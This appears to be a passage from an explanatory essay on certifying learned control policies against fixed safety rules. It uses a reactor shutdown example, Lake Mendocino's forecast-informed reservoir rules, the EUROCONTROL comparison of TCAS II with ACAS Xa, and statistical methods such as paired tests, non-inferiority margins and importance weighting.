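For the reactor, the comparison comes down to one number. Suppose that 80% of demands heat slowly and 20% heat fast, and that the 90 °C rule misses 1 in 100,000 of the slow ones and 4 in 10,000 of the fast ones. Its overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.00001 + 0.2 \times 0.0004 = 0.000088$$

or 8.8 in 100,000. Nearly all the misses are fast batches.

The learned policy shuts down at 95 °C when it classifies the heating as slow and at 80 °C when it classifies it as fast. The higher trip point avoids shutting down harmless batches that would have settled between 90 and 95 °C. When the classification is correct, the policy misses 1 in 100,000 demands of either kind. If it classifies a fast batch as slow, it waits until 95 °C and misses 1 in 100. The opposite error causes an early shutdown, which may waste a batch but does not cause a miss.

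Let *e* be the probability that the policy takes a fast demand for a slow one. Its overall miss rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.00001 + 0.2\,\big[(1-e) \times 0.00001 + e \times 0.01\big] = 0.00001 + 0.001998\,e$$

A policy that never made this mistake would miss 1 in 100,000, almost nine times fewer than the rule. At *e* = 1% it would miss 3 in 100,000, still a large improvement. The two are equal when

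$$e = \frac{0.000088 - 0.00001}{0.001998} \approx 3.9\%$$

Above that, the plant is safer with the old rule. At *e* = 10% the policy misses 21 in 100,000, more than twice as many as the rule. So knowing that one controller uses more information isn't enough to tell which is safer. That depends on the policy's error rate, unless the company keeps 90 °C as a limit the policy cannot override.

The share of fast demands does not affect the break-even point, because both controllers do equally well on slow ones. If fast demands rose from 20% to 40%, any gain or loss from the policy would double, but the break-even point would stay at 3.9%. It depends on how much each judgement changes the chance of a miss. Judging a fast demand correctly lowers that chance by 39 in 100,000, and judging one wrongly raises it by 960 in 100,000, so the policy has to be right about 25 times for every mistake to break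 even.

The company's target is 1 in 10,000, which the policy meets as long as *e* is below about 4.5%. A policy with *e* at 4.2% would therefore qualify for its certificate even though it would make the plant slightly more dangerous than before.

An error rate of a few per cent is much easier to measure than a miss rate of a few in 100,000, but calculating the miss rate from *e* requires an assumption about which batches the policy misjudges. The figure of 1 miss in 100 assumes that the mistakes are spread evenly over the fast batches. A shutdown at 95 °C is in time for any steady rise below 4 degrees a minute. Suppose 1 in 100 fast batches rises faster than that, and the policy misjudges only those. Then *e* is 1%, but every mistake is a miss, and the overall miss rate is about 2 in 1,000, some 23 times worse than the rule. If the policy instead misjudged only batches on the borderline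 between slow and fast, the same 1% would do almost no harm. A certifier who is given *e* should also ask which batches the policy misjudges.

### A reservoir with a fixed limit

Lake Mendocino, in northern California, is a real example of the same choice. The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the lake's dam, Coyote Valley Dam, on a branch of the Russian River, and controls flood releases. A local agency, Sonoma Water, controls releases from the part of the lake reserved for water supply. The two uses conflict because water stored for summer takes up space needed to hold floodwater.

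Lake Mendocino's old rule set a storage threshold that changed only with the calendar. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as 68,400 acre-feet in winter and 111,000 in summer. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The lake holds 116,500 acre-feet before water reaches the emergency spillway. Operators had to lower the lake to the winter limit during October and could not start refilling it until 1 March. They had to release any water above the limit as quickly as feasible, whatever the forecast.

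In December 2012, storms filled the lake past its winter limit, and the operators released water to make room for the next flood. The rain then stopped, but they kept releasing water as the rules required until May, by which time the lake was half full, according to CBS News' *Sonoma County declares dry water supply for Russian River area*. The lake later dried to "a mud puddle" in the drought of 2012 to 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Record heat, melting snow* (2026).

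The rule was only part of the cause. The lake also receives water diverted from the Eel River, and those diversions had fallen by 56% after changes at a hydroelectric plant. The Corps had set the limit in the 1950s and kept it while the inflow shrank.

### How forecasts change the releases

Almost all floods on the Russian River come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that cross the Pacific and that forecasters can sometimes see days before they land. Jasperse and colleagues, whose committee included the Corps, Sonoma Water and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, tested four plans that use this early warning.

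The most ambitious plan drops the seasonal limit and relies on an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show how uncertain the outlook is. A program feeds each forecast of the next 15 days' inflow into a model of the lake, assuming no releases. It then calculates the share of forecasts in which storage passes 111,000 acre-feet. *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools*, from CW3E, the Scripps centre that studies these storms, puts that level 3 feet below the emergency spillway. A "risk curve" sets the largest share allowed at each point in the 15 days. If the share is above the curve, the program works out how much water to release now to bring it back down.

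A second plan, the hybrid, uses the same program but lets operators hold extra water only up to 80,050 acre-feet in midwinter. They must release anything above that as soon as they safely can. The modified hybrid is the same except that refilling can start on 15 February.

The fourth plan needs only one five-day forecast. Operators may normally store 11,000 acre-feet more than the old limit. If the forecast inflow passes 15,000 acre-feet, they return to the old limit, and if it passes 20,000, they drop to 10,000 below it. They go back to a higher limit only when the forecast has fallen 3,000 below the trigger, so that they don't switch limits every day when the forecast hovers near 15,000.

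How far ahead forecasts must be reliable depends on the dam and the river. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026), a Corps presentation, explains that operators need two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. Forecasts of heavy storms must therefore be reliable three to five days ahead. The reactor's five-minute inhibitor imposes the same kind of requirement.

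### Water gained and flood risk

The committee ran all the plans through a model of the river for 1985 to 2017, using the forecasts that current methods would have produced at the time. To cover rarer floods, forecasters scaled up four historical storms to the size expected once in 200 years and once in 500.

| Plan | Median storage on 10 May, against the old rule | Expected flood damage a year | Uncontrolled spill in a 1-in-100-year event, against the old rule |
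|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | – | $15.2 million | – |
| Ensemble, no seasonal limit | +27% | $15.1 million | −61% |
| Hybrid | +15% | $14.9 million | −79% |
| Modified hybrid | +20% | $14.9 million | −80% |
| Five-day forecast | +18% | $15.2 million | −61% |

The forecast plans keep more water in the lake but still reduce spills, because they also allow operators to draw the lake below the old winter limit before an extreme storm, which the old rule never required. In this case, live information reduced both needless releases and overfilling.

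The damage column is weaker evidence than it looks because Lake Mendocino and its larger neighbour, Lake Sonoma, together control only 15% of the land that drains to the river above Guerneville, where most of the damage occurs. Even a badly run lake might hardly change the total. The spill column tests the plans better because it concerns the dam itself. But the model runs for the largest storms also used scaled-up forecasts, and this amounts to assuming that forecasters would anticipate a 500-year storm about as well as the smaller storm it was based on.

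A real storm in February 2019, during the first winter of full trials, showed how that could go wrong. An atmospheric river stalled over the basin when forecasters had not expected it to, so the operators had less warning than usual. They managed the lake safely, but the Corps' local district was then reluctant to ask for permission to start refilling earlier the following year.

If such a surprise came when the lake held 80,050 acre-feet, there would be 36,450 acre-feet of room below the spillway, about a quarter less than the 48,100 available at the old winter limit.

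The amount of water gained in the trials depended heavily on the weather. The winter of 2019 was wet, and the lake ended the season no fuller than it would have been under the old rule. The winter of 2020 was the third driest in 127 years, and forecasts let the operators keep over 11,000 acre-feet more, a gain of 19%. That water probably kept the lake from going dry in October 2021, according to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*.

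### The limits the Corps kept

The ensemble plan without a seasonal limit saved the most water, but the committee rejected it for the time being and recommended the modified hybrid instead. Operators did not trust forecasts enough to work without a fixed bound, and the Corps did not consider an unbounded plan viable. All the plans had to obey the existing limits on how fast releases may change and on the largest release at each lake level, and to keep the minimum flow for fish.

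The US Army Corps of Engineers proposed an even simpler rule in its notice, *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), basing the extra storage on the single five-day forecast rather than the 15-day ensemble. The Corps approved the new manual on 8 October 2025. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that the manual allows up to 11,650 acre-feet above the old limit, at the Corps' discretion, when forecasts and decision tools indicate that this is safe. Talbot and Yeates add that the legal boundary between flood space and water supply has not moved. A fixed threshold still caps the extra storage, and a person makes the decisions within that cap. The case therefore supports using live information but provides little evidence about leaving the decision to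 a program.

Sonoma Water says storage rose by 20% in the first year under the manual. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* reports a total gain of about 54,500 acre-feet at Lake Mendocino from 2017 to March 2026. Both organisations helped to develop the method, but they can at least measure the gain in water directly.

Flood safety is harder to establish. Sonoma Water says that seven years of trials did not increase flooding downstream. But any seven-year period has only about a 7% chance of including a 100-year flood, so a plan that was dangerous only in such floods would probably have produced the same record. Holding more water helps in every dry year, while any harm might not appear for decades. For the largest floods, the evidence for the new rule still comes from the model.

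The result is also specific to this lake, as Jasperse and colleagues say of their own conclusions. Forecasts of heavy rain are best in the American West, where mountains and atmospheric rivers make it more predictable. Talbot and Yeates report lower forecast skill in the centre and Southeast, where thunderstorms and tropical weather bring much of the heavy rain. The Corps is now screening its other dams to see where forecasts are good enough. Where they are not, operators who held extra water would more often have too little room when a storm arrived, so the old seasonal limit could be safer.

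## Comparing the old rule and the new controller on the same situations

The break-even calculation needs the policy's rate of misjudging fast batches, and an assumption about which batches it misjudges. A certifier can avoid both by running the old rule and the new policy on the same demands and counting the misses. The procedure is:

1. Assemble situations in the proportions in which they occur in service.
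2. If the situations come from records, undo whatever the old rule did to them. The log of a batch that the 90 °C rule shut down shows a batch that stayed safe, so a new controller could do nothing on that log and still appear to succeed.
3. Run both controllers on every situation.
4. Calculate the difference in failures, with its uncertainty.
5. Repeat the calculation for subgroups chosen before the test, such as each recipe.

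### Counting disagreements

Suppose the company simulates 1,000,000 demands. The old rule misses 88 and the policy misses 30, and 20 of these are the same demands. The rule alone therefore misses *b* = 68, and the policy alone misses *c* = 10. Only these disagreements affect the comparison. When failures are rare, the reduction in the miss rate and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) are

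$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The policy misses 58 fewer demands per million, with a 95% interval of 41 to 75. If the company had tested each controller on a separate million demands, the interval would have been 37 to 79, and matching the precision of the paired test would have taken about 50% more demands. Pairing helps most when the two controllers tend to fail on the same situations.

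The certifier should also ask to see the 10 demands that only the policy missed. Engineers can replay them and look for a common cause, which may matter more than the average.

### How TCAS II and ACAS Xa decide

Aircraft collision avoidance is a full-scale example. Large airliners worldwide carry TCAS II, which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their positions. It first gives pilots a traffic advisory, a warning to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, but never to turn.

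*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how each system chooses its advice. TCAS II extends the two flight paths in straight lines and calculates the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance. If both are below fixed thresholds, it alerts. It then models a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest vertical speed that achieves the required separation.

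Projecting an aircraft's path in a straight line gives a poor prediction when the pilot is about to level off. An aircraft climbing to level off 1,000 feet below another appears to be heading straight for it. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that more than 80% of TCAS II alerts occur when the aircraft are intentionally and safely separated.

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, looks up its action in a table that engineers computed in advance. They computed it from a probabilistic model of how the aircraft might move under each advisory and a penalty for each undesirable event. In an example Rosenkrans reports, the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert. If those were the only penalties, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

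A method called dynamic programming fills in the table backwards. It starts at the moment of possible collision, where the cost of each position is known, and moves back one time step at a time. For each position and action, it adds the action's cost to the probability-weighted average cost of the positions that might follow, and stores the result. The stored cost of waiting therefore accounts for the option of alerting a moment later. In the 2012 design, the table covered up to 10 million combinations of positions and speeds, and a desktop computer took about ten minutes to fill it. In flight, the system estimates the current situation every second and selects the action with the lowest cost.

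The ACAS Xa table comes from optimisation, not from training on examples of correct advice, although the FAA associates ACAS X with machine learning. (Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for drones.) ACAS Xa still poses the same problem for certifiers as a learned controller, because it weighs several measurements at once and no engineer wrote down what it should do in each situation.

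### Building the encounters

The European comparison of the two systems is EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), prepared for EASA. EUROCONTROL staff started with over 12 million flight hours of radar recordings from nine countries, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. Where a recording included a message that TCAS had issued a resolution advisory, they removed the advisory's effect from the flight path. If the radar failed to record the message, the pilot's manoeuvre would have stayed in the data.

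Recordings contain too few dangerous encounters to compare the systems on safety. EUROCONTROL therefore built an encounter model, a program that generates artificial encounters with the same statistics as real ones. EUROCONTROL took 22,876 recorded encounters, counted how often features such as vertical separation and changes of speed fell within each range, and drew new combinations at random. It set the horizontal miss distance below 500 feet in every artificial encounter. Since both systems move aircraft only vertically, any of these encounters could end in a near collision.

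The result was 9 million encounters, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL ran both systems on them with different assumptions about sensors and pilots. The runs, about 140 million in total, took three months. For yes-or-no outcomes, it used McNemar's test, which relies on cases where the two systems disagree, like those counted for the reactor.

### The risk ratio

In this work a near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The risk ratio measures how much of the danger remains with a collision-avoidance system on board:

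$$R = \frac{\text{near collisions with the system}}{\text{near collisions without it}}$$

The top line includes unresolved near collisions, which the system failed to prevent, and induced ones, which would not have happened without it. With no system on board, the simulated encounters contained 3,835 near collisions. With TCAS II there would be about 188, and with ACAS Xa between 142 and 161.

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
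|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters, pilots comply | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot does not comply | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Resolution advisories on the radar recordings | 1,624 | 638 |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 feet, pilots comply | 0.36% | 0.40% to 0.46% |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory to manoeuvre | 97% | 85% |
| Resolution advisories without at least 5 seconds' warning, other aircraft unequipped | 71 | 104 |
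| Vertical deviations over 300 feet, other aircraft unequipped | 71 | 99 |

EUROCONTROL puts the safety benefit at 16% to 24% when pilots comply and about 47% when one does not, with about 60% fewer advisories. The 24% applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its position over ADS-B. EUROCONTROL's *ADS-B Equipage* lists 99.1% of flights as having the current version in September 2026, so the benefit when pilots comply should now be near 24%, except in encounters with aircraft that have no collision-avoidance system. The 2022 validation assumed that these aircraft probably do not broadcast their position either.

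The benefit also depends on the encounters used in the test. According to Rosenkrans, an engineer working for the FAA told a safety forum in 2014 that, in simulations, a near collision was about 40% to 60% as likely with ACAS X as with TCAS II. In the European validation, it was 76% to 84% as likely. Both the system and the set of encounters had changed in between, so we can't tell from these figures alone which change made the difference.

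### A loss inside an average gain

ACAS Xa did worse between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The risk ratio rose by 12% if the aircraft broadcast their positions and by 30% if they did not. EUROCONTROL traced the extra near collisions to encounters in which both aircraft were climbing or both were descending. ACAS Xa sometimes told one of them to cross the other's altitude and level off, which left them much closer together.

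Averages conceal this kind of loss because each subgroup counts only in proportion to its share of the old failures:

$$\text{overall change} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Here *w* is the share of the old system's failures that fall in subgroup *g*, and *r* is the relative change within it. Encounters between two equipped aircraft, at all altitudes, account for only about 4 of the 188 near collisions that remain with TCAS II, or 2%. Even if all of them occurred in the affected band, a 30% rise would add 0.6% to the total. EUROCONTROL found the loss because it devoted 6.6 million of its 9 million encounters to this subgroup, then scaled the results to match the subgroup's real share.

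Searching subgroups can also produce false alarms. If two controllers are equally good and a team checks 20 subgroups at 95% confidence, on average one subgroup will make the new controller look worse by chance. EUROCONTROL increased this risk by running safety simulations until the results reached significance or its resources ran out. But here the confidence was above 99%, and staff could replay the encounters and see the cause, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

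EUROCONTROL argues that other gains make up for the loss. The risk ratio in this band rises by at most 0.1 percentage points when pilots comply, and falls by 1.8 points when one does not. On those figures, overall risk in the band does not rise if more than 1 pilot in 18 fails to follow an advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings and found that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly.

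The argument is plausible, but it has two weak points. The 1.8 points is an average over all altitudes, but the calculation needs the figure for this band. The simulated pilots also ignored their advisories completely, whereas many real pilots respond late or too gently. A fairer defence may be that an airliner passes through every altitude band, so the same passengers get both the gains and the loss. The reactor company could not use this defence for two plants with different workers.

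### Setting a non-inferiority margin

EUROCONTROL looked for measures on which ACAS Xa was significantly worse, rather than trying to prove it better on all of them. That approach finds large losses if the test is large enough, but almost any controller will show no significant loss in a small test. In a non-inferiority test, the applicant must instead rule out a loss as large as *δ*, a margin the parties agree on beforehand as the largest worsening they would accept. The new controller passes only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate minus the old one's is below *δ*.

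For the reactor, the old rule misses 8.8 demands in 100,000, and the absolute target is 10 in 100,000. The margin should therefore be no more than 1.2 in 100,000, or a policy could pass the comparison and still fail the target. In the test of a million demands, the policy passes easily because, with 95% confidence, it misses at least 4.3 fewer demands per 100,000 than the old rule.

Suppose that 50,000 of those demands used recipe D, and that each controller missed three that the other caught. The estimated difference is zero, and the company could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the upper bound on the change is about 8 more misses per 100,000, nearly seven times the margin. (The formula is rough with so few disagreements, but an exact calculation would lead to the same conclusion.) If the disagreements continued at the same rate, the company would need about 2.3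 million demands with recipe D to get the bound below the margin.

The company will be tempted to ask for a wider margin to avoid that cost. The certifier should set the margin according to the harm the extra failures would do, and leave recipe D out of the certificate if the company can't afford the tests. It can be reasonable to require an overall improvement and allow a small loss in some subgroups, if the certifier states in the certificate who the loss affects.

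European air traffic researchers wrote criteria of this kind for ACAS Xa in 2015, though for developing the system, not approving it. They required a risk ratio at least 5% lower than that of TCAS II. If the overall benefit was substantial, they would tolerate a "marginal degradation" in some altitude bands, but they gave no figure for "marginal". The loss that EUROCONTROL later found can be described as a 30% increase in risk, or as one extra near collision for every 1,000 that would happen with no system. The second description makes the loss sound much smaller, so anyone setting a margin needs to specify whether it is relative to the old system's risk or to the risk with no system.

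ACAS Xa also failed the criterion that at least 95% of very close encounters should trigger an advisory to manoeuvre. American and European working groups accepted the shortfall in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. The missed cases involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no substantial effect on collisions. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, which seems sound given the overall gain.

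### When the encounter model is wrong

In the notation used earlier for the failure rate, the difference between two controllers is

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = \sum_s q(s)\,\big[m_{\text{new}}(s) - m_{\text{old}}(s)\big]$$

If both controllers are equally likely to fail in a situation, that situation adds nothing to the difference between their failure rates, even if the model generates it too often or too rarely. If the model generates every kind of encounter twice as often as it should, the risk ratios stay the same. A comparison can therefore be more trustworthy than either failure rate on its own.

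Errors in the assumed frequencies matter in situations where the controllers behave differently. A certifier can test how much they matter by varying those frequencies. In the affected altitude band, ACAS Xa adds at most 1.2 near collisions to the simulated total, but it prevents at least 27 overall. Encounters in that band between equipped aircraft would have to be more than twenty times as common as assumed in the model for the added near collisions to cancel out those prevented.

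Changing how often each kind of encounter occurs does not help with a kind that the model never generates. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed TCAS and the other obeyed a controller's conflicting instruction. The TCAS version of the time often failed to reverse its advice in such cases. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its previous encounter model did not adequately represent these cases, so a comparison based on that model could have missed the weakness. Version 7.1 of TCAS II corrects the weakness, and in American tests on encounters of this type ACAS Xa was more than three times safer than version 7.1.

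Some modelling errors favour one controller over the other. The simulated pilots who complied responded after five seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which is exactly the response TCAS II was designed for, so this assumption favours the old system. The model's structure, however, came from Lincoln Laboratory in the United States, which developed the ACAS X logic. EUROCONTROL adapted the model and used European data, but any mistaken assumption that the model and the logic still share would make ACAS Xa look better than it is.

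The confidence levels cover only the chance error from drawing 9 million artificial encounters, all built from the features of 22,876 real ones. EUROCONTROL estimates that its model cannot meaningfully distinguish risk ratios that differ by 0.1 percentage points or less. The overall gain of 0.7 to 1.2 points is well above that limit. The loss between 5,000 and 13,500 feet is statistically significant, but at 0.04 to 0.1 points it is too small for the model to measure reliably.

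Running the same comparison on recorded encounters partly checks the results from artificial ones. When the other aircraft was unequipped, ACAS Xa caused 39% more vertical deviations over 300 feet than the old rule on the radar recordings, but 31% fewer on the artificial encounters. EUROCONTROL trusted the recordings more because they pass through fewer steps that could distort them. ACAS Xa issued fewer advisories in both sets, by about 60% on the recordings and 44% on the artificial encounters, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

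Traffic has also changed since the recordings. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) counts 11.1 million flights in 2025, 4.1% more than in 2024. EUROCONTROL's *SESAR 3 IRINA Workshop* (2026) includes a plan to revisit the encounter model for ACAS Xu, the drone version, and make sure it represents European airspace.

### Failures that both controllers share

When both controllers fail in the same situation, the measured difference between them does not change. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. The FAA's TCAS programme manager later told investigators that TCAS and ACAS Xa, with their current settings, would both have given only a traffic advisory, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. Both systems suppress resolution advisories near the ground. A paired comparison would have scored this accident as a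 tie, so the certifier still needs an absolute failure rate for the new controller.

### What service can confirm

FlightGlobal reports that American and European regulators have acted to permit ACAS X, but that EASA's recommendation did not make ACAS Xa compulsory. The old and new systems may therefore share the airspace for years.

In service, a reduction in advisories is much easier to confirm than an improvement in safety. At the rates found on the recordings, TCAS II would issue about 135 resolution advisories in a million flight hours and ACAS Xa about 53, and airlines could soon detect that difference. EUROCONTROL estimates that Europe has one mid-air collision about every 10 years with TCAS II and would have one about every 3 years without it. If ACAS Xa reduced collisions by 24%, the interval would grow from about 10 years to about 13, and nobody could confirm that change within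 the life of the equipment.

Those estimates also imply that TCAS II leaves about 30% of the collision risk in real operations, compared with 4.9% in simulations where pilots complied and their equipment worked. EUROCONTROL concludes that getting pilots to follow advisories would improve safety more than better logic would.

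## Deciding which evidence for the fixed rule still counts

Suppose the 90 °C rule has run for ten years on the company's hundred vessels without a runaway. The company also has laboratory measurements of the reaction, reports of trials that engineers ran before the plant opened, and software tests. It wants to submit all of this with the learned policy. Statisticians can use a formula to discount old operating evidence, but somebody first has to decide which parts are relevant.

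The service record is weaker evidence than it looks, even for the old rule. At five demands per vessel a year, ten years of service give 5,000 demands. With no misses among them, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 6 in 10,000, which is six times the rate the company wants to claim for the new policy.

### Four questions about old evidence

For each piece of evidence, the certifier can ask whether the demands, the effects of actions, the causes of failure and people's reactions stay the same under the learned policy.

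Pumps fail and cooling water warms up in summer whichever controller the company installs, so maintenance records still help estimate how often these demands occur. But the policy lets slow batches run on to 95 °C, which the old rule never did. If residue builds up faster on the thermometer at those temperatures, the policy creates a kind of demand that the old records don't contain.

The margin analysis rests on two measurements, the 115 °C limit and the five minutes the inhibitor takes to work. Both describe the vessel, so the company can keep them, but not the conclusion engineers drew from them, which assumed a shutdown at 90 °C. A batch that warms at 4.5 degrees a minute peaks at 112.5 °C after a shutdown at 90 °C, but at 117.5 °C, above the limit, after one at 95 °C. The inhibitor may also work more slowly in a hotter batch, and if laboratory staff only started the measurement at 90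 °C, nobody knows whether it does.

The old rule does not use the flow meter, so ten years of records would show no missed shutdown caused by a faulty meter even if the meter had been wrong every week.

The old rule's good record is partly due to the operators. Suppose ten batches a year start to overheat in each vessel, and operators rescue five of them with the second cooling pump, so the rule faces only five demands. If operators leave all ten to the less predictable policy, demands rise to ten a year, and runaways double even if the policy has the same miss rate as the rule.

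| Evidence for the 90 °C rule | What the company can keep | What it has to show again |
|---|---|---|
| Margin analysis | The 115 °C limit, the heat released, the inhibitor's time at 90 °C | That shutdowns at the policy's own trip points come in time |
| Trials before opening | That the valve opens and the inhibitor mixes at 90 °C | The same at 80 °C and 95 °C |
| Service history | How often pumps fail and how each recipe warms | How often the controller misses, and how often operators step in |
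| Software tests | Tests of the code that reads the instruments and opens the valve | Tests of the decision itself |

### Why code coverage means little for a network

The old program contains one decision, which is to open the valve if the temperature is 90 °C or more. A tester uses this requirement to write tests at 89.9 and 90.0 °C, then checks code coverage. If the tests don't exercise a branch, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code. Coverage is informative because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason.

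One layer of a typical neural network computes

$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

where *x* holds the readings, *W* and *b* hold numbers set in training, and the maximum replaces negative results with zero. The processor does the same arithmetic whatever the readings are, which is why one test can score 100%.

Counting each maximum as a branch doesn't help a tester much. A handful of tests may show every unit in the layer both on (above zero) and off, but the network's behavior depends on the combination of units that are on. With three readings as input, a single layer of 100 units can divide the possible readings into as many as 166,751 regions, each with its own linear formula. No engineer wrote a requirement for any of these regions, and a correct answer at one point in a region doesn't show that the answers elsewhere in it are correct.

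Bezzecchi and colleagues call the same problem a loss of traceability, because nobody can link an individual weight in a network to a requirement. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of existing aerospace standards, explains why engineers cannot reliably apply those standards to machine learning.

Tests of the surrounding code remain useful as long as that code and its computer stay the same. If the computer changes, EASA's guidance calls for an analysis of which assurance work to redo, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Engineers also train the network on a large machine and then convert it to run on a small one, a step the old rule never needed, and the conversion can alter the output. Agogino and colleagues therefore recommend evidence of performance during development, after training ends,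 and after the conversion.

### What the service logs never show

The company's engineers can work out from the logs what the policy would have done with each recorded batch, but this isn't enough to judge the policy. The policy and the fixed rule differ only when one would shut a batch down and the other would let it run. Because the rule always does the same thing on the same side of its threshold, the logs contain no record of what happens when a controller shuts a batch down at 80 °C or lets one run on to 95 °C.

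Statisticians have a standard formula for judging a new policy from an old one's logs, called importance weighting. Let *x* be the readings in a logged batch, *a* the action the old controller took, and *y* the loss, which is 1 for a runaway and 0 otherwise. Write π_b(*a*|*x*) for the probability that the old policy takes action *a* on those readings, and π_e(*a*|*x*) for the new one. The estimated failure rate per batch is

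$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}\;y_i$$

Suppose an old controller shut down a random fifth of the batches in some situation, and the new one would shut down four fifths. Each logged shutdown counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, and each batch left running counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The weighted log has the mix of actions the new controller would have produced, so the estimate is right on average.

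Reweighting the logged batches works only if there is overlap, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take in the same situation. Under the 90 °C rule, that chance is always 0 or 1. Where the new policy would have done the opposite of the rule, the logged batch gets a weight of zero and adds no failures to the total. A policy that always did the opposite of the rule would therefore get an estimated failure rate of zero.

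A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*. If a policy differs from the rule on 5% of batches, this variant returns the rule's record on the 95% where the two match.

The company could create some overlap by shutting down a random 1 in 50 of the batches that reach 80 °C, which would waste product but endanger nobody. It would be irresponsible to let random batches continue past 90 °C to see which ones run away.

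### How the weights grow over a sequence

A shutdown ends the batch, so the reactor involves one decisive action. A doctor adjusting a drip, or a program dosing insulin, acts again and again, and each action affects what comes next. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight of a whole sequence of *H* steps as the product of the ratios, where *s* is the state at each step:

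$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If an old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin and a new one is deterministic, each step on which they agree has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, so a log of 20 such steps has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A single disagreement makes the weight zero. With 10,000 logs of 20 steps, there is a 99% chance that none matches the new policy at every step, which makes the estimated failure rate zero. If one matches and ended in failure, the estimate is about 105, although no failure rate can exceed 1.

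Collecting more data does not solve the problem of long sequences. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of logs needed can grow as 2 to the power *H*, and that this is also true of the variant with normalised weights. According to *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), the plain estimate is unbiased but converges to zero as the sequence lengthens. The same paper shows that, under some assumptions, weighting by how often each policy visits a state can slow the growth in error from exponential to polynomial, though this method also needs overlap.

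A certifier who receives an estimate of this kind can ask for the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

If 999 logs have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 500, the 1,000 logs are worth about four.

### What a threshold reveals about itself

Logs from a fixed rule do allow one comparison. Babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth count as having "very low birth weight", and many American hospitals give them extra care. A baby of 1,490 grams is otherwise much like one of 1,510 grams, so a jump in the death rate at the line suggests an effect of the care. The method, regression discontinuity, fits a curve on each side of the threshold *c* and measures the gap:

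$$\tau(c) = \lim_{x\uparrow c}\mathbb{E}[y\mid x] \;-\; \lim_{x\downarrow c}\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$$

Douglas Almond, Joseph Doyle and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, found that the first-year death rate was 5.5% just above the 1,500-gram line and about one percentage point lower just below it. Alan Barreca and colleagues (2011), in *Saving Babies?*, then showed that this result was highly sensitive to leaving out babies recorded very close to 1,500 grams. Even a sound estimate applies only to babies of about that weight. A hospital that wanted to use several measurements to choose which babies to treat, including some of 1,800 grams, would need other evidence.

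The reactor logs can't even be used for the comparison at 90 °C, because the shutdown rule checks the temperature continuously, whereas a nurse weighs a baby once. A batch that peaked at 89.9 °C had stopped warming by itself, but one that reached 90.1 °C was still warming when the rule acted, so the two might have had very different outcomes even without the rule.

### Two transfusion thresholds and an individual policy

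In a randomised trial, researchers deliberately arrange for both actions to be taken. Doctors often decide whether to give a blood transfusion by measuring haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red cells, and for decades the customary threshold was 10 grams per decilitre. In *A Multicenter, Randomized, Controlled Clinical Trial of Transfusion Requirements in Critical Care* (1999), Paul Hébert and colleagues assigned 838 intensive-care patients to a threshold of either 7 or 10. Within 30 days, 18.7% of patients in the lower-threshold group and 23.3% in the other had died, a difference that chance could explain.

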